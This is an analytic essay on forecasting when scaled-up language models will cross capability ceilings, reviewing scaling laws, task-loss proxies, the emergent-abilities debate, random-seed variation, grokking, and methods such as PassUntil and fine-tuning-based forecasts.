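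The two-step method can use models trained with less compute, since task loss keeps falling even while models still score at chance. A developer could reasonably fit both laws and treat the gap between their predictions as part of the uncertainty. Neither law gives a reliable interval by itself, and Krajewski's team acknowledges reporting average errors without calibrated intervals.

### What the task loss leaves out

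Task loss ignores the wrong answers, and one of them can gain probability faster than the right one. An invented question with four options shows how this breaks the link between compute and score:

| Training compute | Loss on right answer | Probability of right answer | Most likely wrong answer | Right answer's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 50% | right |
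| 10^23 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 40% | wrong |
| 10^24 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 50% | right |

The probabilities of the four options don't add up to one because the model could also have continued with some other text. In the second column, the loss falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, so a forecaster could extrapolate it with a straight line. Converting the loss into a probability makes the trend curved but keeps the models in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total for all four options makes the result depend on the wrong answers too, and by this measure the largest model looks no better than the smallest. The last column records only which option was most probable.

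Schaeffer and colleagues followed these transformations through five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they calculated how strongly a model's score correlated with its training compute. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That fell to about 40% when the score was the right answer's share of the probability assigned to the options, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score, a graded measure that had smoothed out sudden jumps in Schaeffer's earlier work, didn't restore it.

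Schaeffer's team argues that these fluctuations don't cancel over thousands of questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one. This can make a two-step forecast fail, but it doesn't have to. If the probability of wrong answers falls at a steady rate as the loss falls, the S-curve will include their average effect. That seems to have happened on MMLU and HellaSwag, where Bhagia's forecasts were good.

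One remedy is to include the wrong answers in the intermediate measure. Bhagia's team tried this with a loss that compares the right option with the others. The average error in converting the loss to a score fell from 3.6% to 2.75%, but the error in the final MMLU forecast rose from less than 1 point to between 9 and 10. The new loss varied so little between models that small errors in predicting it caused large errors in the predicted score. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to a score of 83%.

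Other measures may work better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated the ARC Challenge score of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, over the course of its training. The typical error was 13 points for a curve based on the loss, 7 for an S-curve in the number of training steps, and 2 for a curve based on a new proxy. Schaeffer's team suggests predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. These probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the right answer, but they vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer.

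### Tests that do not follow the curve

Successful forecasts are weak evidence of how many tests are predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the models and 46 tests from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They sorted the tests by how scores changed as pretraining loss fell. On 18 of the tests (39%), scores improved smoothly, following a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed suddenly.

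The 39% figure is not the success rate of the two-step method. Tests with a sudden climb fit an S-curve better than a line, and Lourie and colleagues counted them as irregular because an S-curve is hard to extend from its flat part. A forecaster whose ladder already reaches the climb could predict scores on some of these tests. But many of the other irregular tests, which were ordinary and widely used, would not fit any smooth rising curve.

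The team also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. It compared models trained on two collections of web text and other material, C4 and RedPajama:

- On HellaSwag, both groups of models followed the same curve when the team measured loss on C4. When it measured loss on computer code, the C4 models appeared to score much better at the same loss.
- On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models came out ahead with loss measured on C4, and the C4 models came out ahead with loss measured on code.

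This is probably because RedPajama contains a good deal of code, and training on code lowers a model's loss on code without making it much better at everyday reasoning. The reversals are a serious problem for anyone comparing different developers' models by loss. They matter less to a developer whose small and large models all train on the same mixture.

Changes in the test procedure can matter even then. Other researchers trained a second collection of models and ran ten of the same tests in a slightly different way. Three of the ten showed a different trend. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the first collection but followed a clean curve in the second, which used more answer options per question. BoolQ scores showed a trend in the first collection but not in the second, only because the second group of models covered too narrow a range of losses. A test that shows no trend over a narrow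 range of losses may therefore show one over a wider range.

Lourie's team allows that better techniques may remove some of these problems, and better tuning is one candidate. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues note that scaling laws for test scores have the same difficulties as scaling laws for loss, and compound them. A badly tuned small model therefore adds a misleading point to both curves.

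### When equal loss means equal ability

There is good evidence that loss is a reliable guide among models trained on the same text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training recipe at a time. In nearly every case, a model's task loss followed a power law in its loss on general text. Changing the pretraining data shifted the whole curve. The tokenizer and architecture had a small effect, and the model's size, the optimizer settings and the length of text it processes at once had hardly any.

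Both results appear in the team's figures for models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba is a quite different type of network.

| Pretraining text | Network | Average loss on general text | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
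| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |

The Llama models trained on C4 and on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, have the same loss on general text, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Task losses are much closer between two networks trained on the same text. A developer therefore has to train the ladder on the target run's data, and last year's S-curve may be useless if the data has changed.

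Training data may also explain an older result in which the model with the lower loss scored worse on a test. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) compared GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and OPT, with 66 billion, on text from Wikipedia. GPT-J had the lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), at 7.4 against 7.6, but OPT was better at picking out true statements, at 57.7% against 53.5%. The two models had different mixtures of training text, so the case is compatible with Mayilvahanan's result.

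In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues rely on this result but state it somewhat more strongly than Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed, saying that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if the data is the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task loss rather than scores, so the problem of wrong answers remains. The models they trained themselves were small, and their tests were multiple-choice. They also cite one exception, a recipe that starts with a shallow network and adds layers during training, which changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

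What counts as "close" also depends on what the forecast is for. On FineWeb-Edu, the Llama model's loss was slightly better than Mamba's on general text but 0.16 worse on the task. In the invented example, a quarter of that difference lowered the score from 63% to 44%. Given Mayilvahanan's finding, a developer choosing between recipes can reasonably apply one architecture's curve to another. For a forecast near a ceiling, the developer should still build the ladder with the target model's architecture.

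Finally, a lower loss need not mean more correct answers even on identical questions, because loss also depends on how confident a model is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyze a simple case in which a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence c, and is right a fraction a of the time:

loss = −a × log(c) − (1 − a) × log(1 − c)

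A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.70 has a loss of 0.61. A model that is right 75% of the time with a confidence of 0.95 has a loss of 0.79, because confident mistakes add so much to it. At that confidence, the second model would have to be right 81% of the time to match the first model's loss.

To see how often this happens in practice, Veličković's team trained a small transformer to say whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, checkpoints with lower loss were usually more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher loss tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

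This is a toy problem, and the two-step method partly avoids the breakdown by fitting the relation between loss and score on the test itself. But the relation broke down on longer and harder tasks, and tests for ceilings tend to contain more of these than most training text does. A developer can at least check whether the models on its ladder with lower task loss also score higher on the ceiling's own test, as long as they can solve any of its tasks.

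## Whether abilities appear suddenly, and how much the choice of metric explains

The two-step method needs some small models that already do better than chance on the ceiling's test. Sometimes every model on the ladder scores zero, or no better than guessing, and then a much larger model does well. Researchers call such abilities emergent, but they disagree about how many of the jumps come from changes in the models and how many from the way people score the answers. The disagreement matters for ceilings because developers get no warning from small models that all score zero.

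### Scores that stay flat and then climb

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the usual definition: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. It follows, they argue, that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of cases from earlier work, including these:

| Test | Models near chance | Models clearly above chance |
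|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | Smaller versions of GPT-3 | GPT-3 at 2×10^22 operations |
| The same arithmetic | Smaller versions of Google's LaMDA | LaMDA at 10^23 |
| MMLU | GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla up to about 10^22 | The same families at 3×10^23 to 5×10^23 |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | GPT-3 and Chinchilla up to about 5×10^23 | Google's PaLM at 2.5×10^24 |

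*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports a sharp jump in GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80% of the time. Ganguli's team considers this consistent with a smooth loss curve, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model does and can change quickly while the average barely moves, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages.

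GPT-3's scores on Word in Context stayed flat as the model grew, and even the largest version did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google instead scaled up a model of the usual one-directional kind, which scored above chance at about ten times GPT-3's compute. A forecaster who had accepted the GPT-3 team's explanation would not have predicted that improvement.

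The compute at which an ability appears can vary between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance but the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. A developer with a better training recipe can therefore reach an ability with less compute than results from older models would suggest.

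These curves have few points. GPT-3's score on addition went from 8% to 80% between two neighboring models, but the larger one took about 13 times as much compute. The score could have climbed steadily between them, but there was no model in that range to measure.

### How steady improvement can produce a jump

The best-known reply came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their main argument runs as follows:

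1. As models grow, the loss per token falls smoothly, so the probability p of getting any one token of an answer right rises smoothly.
2. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has n tokens and the errors are independent, the probability of that is about p^n.
3. This number stays near zero until p is high and then climbs steeply. The jump therefore comes from the scoring rule, and a rule that gave partial credit for the same answers would show steady progress.

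For an answer of ten tokens, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per token improves from 0.50 to 0.80 makes less than half as many mistakes, but its score only reaches 11%. Improving accuracy per token by another 15 points, to 0.95, adds 49 points to the score.

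Schaeffer and colleagues add two reasons why the curve can look even more sudden than this. First, the test may have too few questions. A model at 0.50 would get about one answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score exactly zero on a test of 200 questions. Second, there may be too few large models, which leaves almost no data points on the steep part of the curve.

Multiple-choice scores can jump for a different reason: a model gains nothing until the right answer overtakes the most probable wrong one.

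### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer's team first tested the argument on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores jumped with model size when the team required the whole answer to be right, but improved smoothly when it scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. After generating more test questions, the team found that even the smallest models got a few complete answers right. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^n implies. All three results fit the argument, although only four models were available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

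The second test covered published results on BIG-Bench. Wei had annotated emergent abilities by hand, 137 of them according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the annotated jumps appeared under two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, neither of which gives partial credit. When the team rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, a graded measure, the jumps disappeared.

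The 92% figure is suggestive, but it would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Some of the other metrics are sharp too, so the remaining 8% is not a count of the real jumps. Schaeffer's team also warns that searching enough combinations of task, metric and model family will turn up some jumps by chance. The team puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its own figures multiply to only about 88,000.

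For the third test, the team deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One network's ability to reconstruct images improved smoothly with size, but when the team counted an image as a success only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to switch on at a certain size. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not which jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

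### Jumps in the loss itself

The loss on a task can fall smoothly but much faster than the loss on general text, as GPT-3's addition scores show. Under Schaeffer's formula, the negative logarithm of the score equals n times the loss per token. This value was 2.53 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.22 for the largest one, so the loss on addition must have fallen about elevenfold while compute rose about thirteenfold. With Epoch's constants, the same increase in compute removes only about 37% of the loss above the floor on general text. The scoring rule explains why the score looked flat at first, but not why addition improved so much faster than general text prediction. A forecast based only on the general loss would have missed that improvement.

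Wei and colleagues had themselves found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. This supports Schaeffer's side, but they could not use the loss to predict the size at which the scores would rise. In a later reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points out that the loss itself bends sharply for one of the tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

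Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offer broader evidence of this kind in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and evaluated the checkpoints on twelve tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. The threshold was the same for all three model sizes.

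Du's team also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. All of them stayed close to chance on these four tests, so a developer with only these models would have had no trend to extrapolate.

To check whether the scoring rule was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as it had in Schaeffer's analysis, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement doesn't reflect any gain in ability. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it spreads its probability evenly instead, its score improves to 0.75, even though its answers still don't depend on the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only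 scores below 0.75 as progress, and none of the models scored below 0.75 before the threshold. They suspect that the same problem affects Schaeffer's LaMDA result, where they estimate that only the largest model did better than guessing.

I find this objection to the Brier score convincing, but the thresholds themselves are weaker evidence of sudden change than they look. 

After the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so a developer with a few models past that point could extend the curve. The continuous check also covered only two of the four tests. On MMLU, small models may score poorly partly because they can't handle the multiple-choice format. Bhagia's accurate MMLU forecasts avoided that format by scoring the text of the answers. Du's team thinks difficulty better explains the threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

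Other developers can't use the figure of 2.2, because it depends on Du's training text and tokenizer. They can find the threshold for their own recipe only by training a model that crosses it.

Jumps can be sharper in single examples. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that the model had already seen once. The probability of the right next number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

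Baherwani's team traced the change to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a network uses. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier checkpoint could also do most of the task. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model. However, the tasks were very simple, and a test with thousands of varied questions would average over many such changes.

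That averaging probably explains why the total loss can be so smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) split the loss by groups of similar examples and found frequent breakthroughs that the overall curve hid. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

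### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false and use it as an approximation. It is good enough to explain the shape of a curve but much less reliable for calculating a score.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit addition right about half the time. If the answer has two digits, that implies an accuracy of about 0.71 per digit, which would give 35% over three digits. The model actually scored 8% on three-digit addition. Longer sums have more steps, and each step is harder, so a forecaster can't predict accuracy on long tasks by measuring per-step accuracy on short ones and raising it to a higher power.

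An average can also hide a single weak step. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, finds that a model that is consistently wrong on one step will almost never finish, even if it handles the rest well. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the other one 5% of the time. Its average accuracy is about 0.90, so the p^n formula gives a score of 33%, but its real score is below 5%. If the next model does the weak step correctly 95% of the time, the average accuracy rises by only 9 points, but the real score rises to 87%. This jump comes from a real change in one skill, which the scoring rule magnifies.

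Errors that cluster in certain questions have the opposite effect. If a model gets every step right on half the questions and 60% of the steps right on the others, its average accuracy per step is 80%. The formula gives a score of 11%, but the model completes half the questions. A developer who used the formula would badly underestimate how close the model was to a ceiling.

The same formula gives the length of task that a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) assumes that a model has the same accuracy p at every step, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model doesn't correct its own errors. The model can then complete tasks of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. For a success rate of 50%, an accuracy of 0.90 allows about 7 steps, 0.99 allows 69 and 0.999 allows 693. Improvements that look negligible on short questions can therefore make a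 large difference on long tasks.

Real models break these assumptions, so they can do worse or better than the formula predicts. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), which studies a 196-step calculation, cites evidence that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. But a model that checks its work can recover from an error that, under the formula, would make the whole task fail.

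### Identical recipes, different results

Most scaling curves are based on one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not.

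As the models got larger, the most common result among training runs jumped from failure to success at a particular size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Someone who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the random seeds.

This result partly supports both sides of the debate. The probability of success changes smoothly, but each model either has the skill or lacks it. The models still fell into these two groups when Zhao's team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss. There was also a minimum size, since models with a single layer never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide the team made them.

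Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch 80 times was impractical, so they randomized its last attention layer and its output layer and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near zero because they had not relearned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models relearned the format on the same mixture. The models' losses on ordinary training text did not fall into separate groups, so they could not have been used to identify which models would succeed.

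A forecast of the average score can mislead a developer when the results split like this. Suppose the invented run of 10^26 operations has a 60% chance of scoring 4% and a 40% chance of scoring 94%, depending on whether the model learns a key skill. The average score is 40%, below the ceiling of 50%, but the run still has a 40% chance of exceeding it.

It is unclear how often this happens in frontier models. Zhao's and Baherwani's teams found that larger models learn a given skill more reliably, which should make old skills less dependent on luck. But a capability ceiling is likely to concern skills that models have only just begun to learn. Forecasts would be more reliable for a test that draws on many separate skills than for one that depends on a single skill, because good luck on some skills would partly offset bad luck on others.

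### Progress that the scores do not show

Studies of "grokking" give the clearest examples of gradual progress underlying a sudden jump in score. Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts getting new ones right only much later. Researchers first saw it in small networks learning arithmetic puzzles such as modular division, where numbers wrap around as on a clock.

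Barak (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sudden learning in a network that must determine whether a few positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones, without being told which positions count. The error stays at chance for a long time and then drops abruptly. During the flat period, the network's weights on the relevant positions are already growing, so it makes steady progress that neither the loss nor the error shows. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) developed measures of this kind of hidden progress for grokking by analyzing the computation inside the network.

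These results are encouraging for predicting abilities before they appear, but tracking the weights on the relevant positions requires knowing which positions are relevant, which is the solution to the puzzle. Nobody knows in comparable detail how a language model would carry out a long research project or a cyberattack.

Grokking experiments also differ from frontier training because their networks see a small set of examples many times. Du and colleagues suggest that something similar could still happen in pretraining, since a model may have mastered one pattern, such as addition, while still learning most of the text. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for the effect in OLMoE, an open language model, by comparing the model's loss on training text with its results on tests of mathematics, code and other subjects.

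### What a forecaster needs from a smooth measure

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the scoring rule part of the definition of emergence, along with the series of models and the test data. On that view, the same ability can be sudden under one rule and gradual under another, and both descriptions are correct. Much of the debate then comes down to three separate questions:

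- Does any measure of the ability improve smoothly as models grow?
- Does the developer know that measure before the run, and how to convert it into a test score?
- Does the ceiling itself use that measure?

Schaeffer's experiments mainly test whether a smooth measure exists. One does for arithmetic, and probably for many other tasks. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

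Before a model can do a complex task, its developer may not know which metric would show gradual progress towards it. Windows on Theory argues that people often can't break such a task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise warns that a focus on smooth metrics may be hindsight bias if researchers find them only after the jump in ability.

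So the forecaster needs to know the measure in advance and have a reliable way to convert it into a score. In his reply to Schaeffer's side, Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very valuable if it predicted the all-or-nothing score, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. Bhagia's two-step forecasts have since provided some such evidence, but they relied on small models that had started to beat chance, so they don't show that the method works when every small model scores zero.

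The ceiling can be set on a measure other than the smooth one, provided that the conversion between them is accurate. In the simple model with ten independent steps, a ceiling of 50% corresponds to an accuracy of 0.933 per step. If the forecast of that accuracy could be off by 0.02 either way, the score could be anywhere from 40% to 62%. For a task of a hundred steps, the ceiling corresponds to an accuracy of 0.993 per step, and an error of just 0.002 produces about the same range. A developer who knows the right smooth measure can therefore make a forecast, but for long tasks they have to predict that measure very precisely.

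### Ceilings that count only complete success

A developer could make the forecast easier by defining the ceiling in terms of partial credit, but the ceiling would then be less closely tied to the harm it is meant to prevent. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is of little use even though it is close. DeepMind's report likewise says that the nonlinear metric is often the one people care about.

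The same is true of many dangerous abilities. The user in the Frontier Model Forum's weapons example has only basic technical training and may be unable to notice or repair a mistake, so instructions with one serious error could fail completely. A cyberattack that gets through nine of ten defenses may also achieve nothing. For such threats, the steep part of the curve reflects a real change in what people can do with the model, even if the steepness comes entirely from p^n.

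A model that only partly succeeds is more dangerous when an expert uses it. With an accuracy of 0.80 per step, a model completes a ten-step task alone 11% of the time. If an expert does five of the steps without error, the pair succeeds 33% of the time. Repeated attempts also help if the user can tell which one worked. With ten independent attempts at 11% each, at least one would succeed about 68% of the time. A model can therefore score low on a single unaided attempt and still be useful to a skilled and patient attacker, so the developer has to choose test conditions that match the people it is worried about.

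## Forecasting tests on which small models score zero

Tests for capability ceilings tend to consist of hard reasoning problems or agent tasks, and small models usually solve none of them. If all the smaller models a developer trains score zero, the developer has no trend from which to predict a larger model's score.

A model that fails all 200 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). In the invented example, that range includes the success rates of both the model trained with 10^22 operations and the one trained with 10^23, although the second succeeds about ten times as often.

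Researchers have looked for a better signal in very rare successes, in small models fine-tuned on the task, in measures that don't require the model to solve anything, and in the scores of existing larger models.

### Measuring very small success rates

Small models can often solve a hard task if they try enough times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, use this to measure success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows:

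1. The model generates an answer, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities, and a program checks the answer immediately.
2. The model keeps trying until it has produced one or two correct answers or has made about 100,000 attempts. The number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts is the estimated success rate.
3. The researcher repeats this for a series of small models and fits the formula success rate = exp(−c/N^α), where N is the number of parameters.
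4. The researcher puts the target model's size into the formula.

This is Krajewski's one-step law with model size in place of compute. Hu's team fitted it to the whole test as a single curve. The team also fitted a separate curve for each question, because small models may already do well on easy questions while failing all the hard ones. For questions that the small models almost never solved, the team predicted the loss on the reference answer and converted it into a success rate using the relation it had found on easier questions.

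The team trained two series of models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the success rates of models with 2.4 billion parameters. They trained series 1 on code alone and series 2 on a mixture of code and other text.

| Test | Series | Actual success rate | Forecast, one curve per test | Forecast, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
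| HumanEval | 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 2 | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (name the film) | 2 | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the best of the eight forecasts, in the top row, which was off by only 0.05% of the actual rate. The worst was off by 21%. These are still good results for tests on which an ordinary evaluation would have shown almost nothing.

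However, the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest small model and took about 2.6 times the compute. None of the actual success rates was above 6%, so the experiment doesn't show whether the formula holds all the way up to a ceiling of 50%.

There is some evidence that the formula often won't hold. Hu's team measured eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, success rose faster with size than the formula allows. On the other three, some of the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. The team calls the faster rise "accelerated emergence" and proves that it can't be explained by tasks having multiple steps. If every step follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows down relative to the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits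 it. The team suggests that a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that the one that improves fastest with size eventually takes over. It describes its evidence for this as superficial, and it didn't use the fitted curves to predict a larger model's performance.

Acceleration makes a forecast too low, as it did in the invented example when the developer fitted the one-step law to the two smallest models.

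Cost is also a problem, because an estimate based on one or two successes is very rough. Measuring a success rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 100 successes, and so about ten million attempts, although averaging over many questions reduces the number needed for each. That may be affordable for short programs but not for long agent tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a test of repairing software, reports that the top model costs $1.29 and takes nearly ten minutes per task. At that price, 100,000 attempts at a single task would cost $129,000. Small models are much cheaper to run, but the number of attempts needed would still be a serious obstacle.

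The checking also has to be extremely reliable. If a model truly succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a checker that wrongly accepts one answer in 100,000 doubles the measured rate. Hu's team removed films whose titles are common words from Emoji Movie because a model could name them by luck. Lucky guesses are also why PassUntil doesn't yet work on multiple-choice tests.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

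Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that small models start to beat chance if they first train on examples of the task. The more examples they get, the weaker a model can be and still improve. The team measures how this starting point moves with the number of examples, then works backwards to where it would be without any fine-tuning:

1. Save a series of checkpoints from a small model's pretraining, all of which score at chance when they see only a few examples in the prompt.
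2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, D, going down to a few hundred.
3. Describe the scores with a line that is flat and then rises: score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B. Here L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, and E is the loss at which the score starts to improve.
4. Let E depend on the number of examples, E = k × (log D)^α + C, and fit all the constants together.
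5. Set D to the number of examples in the prompt. The resulting E is the predicted starting point for a model without fine-tuning.

The team made the forecasts with checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the real one. To see how far ahead the method works, the team removed the later checkpoints and repeated the fit. The method could still predict the starting point from models trained with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

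The team counts an error of 0.1 nats as a success, which is a loose standard for predicting a ceiling. With Epoch's constants, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats from its level at 10^22 operations takes about eight times the compute, so a forecast could count as successful even if its error, converted to compute, were larger than the increase in compute it covered. At 10^26 operations, the loss is only 0.063 nats above its floor, so an error of 0.1 would make the forecast useless. The conversion is rough because the constants come from other models. Many of the team's errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats, but a developer planning a very large run would need to show that they stay small.

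Snell's team also tried a harder case, a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.16% of them. After fine-tuning the models on different amounts of data, the team predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check the prediction without a larger model trained on the same data.

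The method predicts where improvement begins, but gives at most a rough guess at the score after that. It is most useful when the predicted starting point lies well beyond the end of the planned run, because the base model should then stay near zero. If the starting point comes before the end of the run, the developer knows that the model will solve some tasks but not whether it will solve more than half.

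A capability ceiling applies to the model after all its post-training, so working back to no fine-tuning may also be the wrong choice. If the developer plans to fine-tune the finished model on similar tasks, the score will start to rise earlier than the method predicts for the base model. A safer forecast would estimate when the score will start to rise given the amount of task-like data that post-training will include.

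Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out abilities that are already there. They also warn that fine-tuning may help less on agent tasks, which combine many skills. A forecast four times ahead in compute is far short of the thousandfold gap over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's score on programming problems, though smaller models could already solve those problems some of the time.

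### Measures based on an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a relatively high probability to an expert's solution. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work that used simpler tasks as proxies for harder ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses the hard task itself and measures how well a model predicts a written solution to it.

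The model reads the expert's solution without generating anything. At each token, the researcher records how the model's prediction compares with the expert's token, such as whether that token was among the model's five most likely choices. There are ten such measures, including the loss and the model's uncertainty, and eight ways to average each, such as giving more weight to rare tokens. This makes 80 proxy metrics. The expert can be a person or a stronger model. In the experiments, the researchers used only other models as experts and didn't remove solutions with wrong answers.

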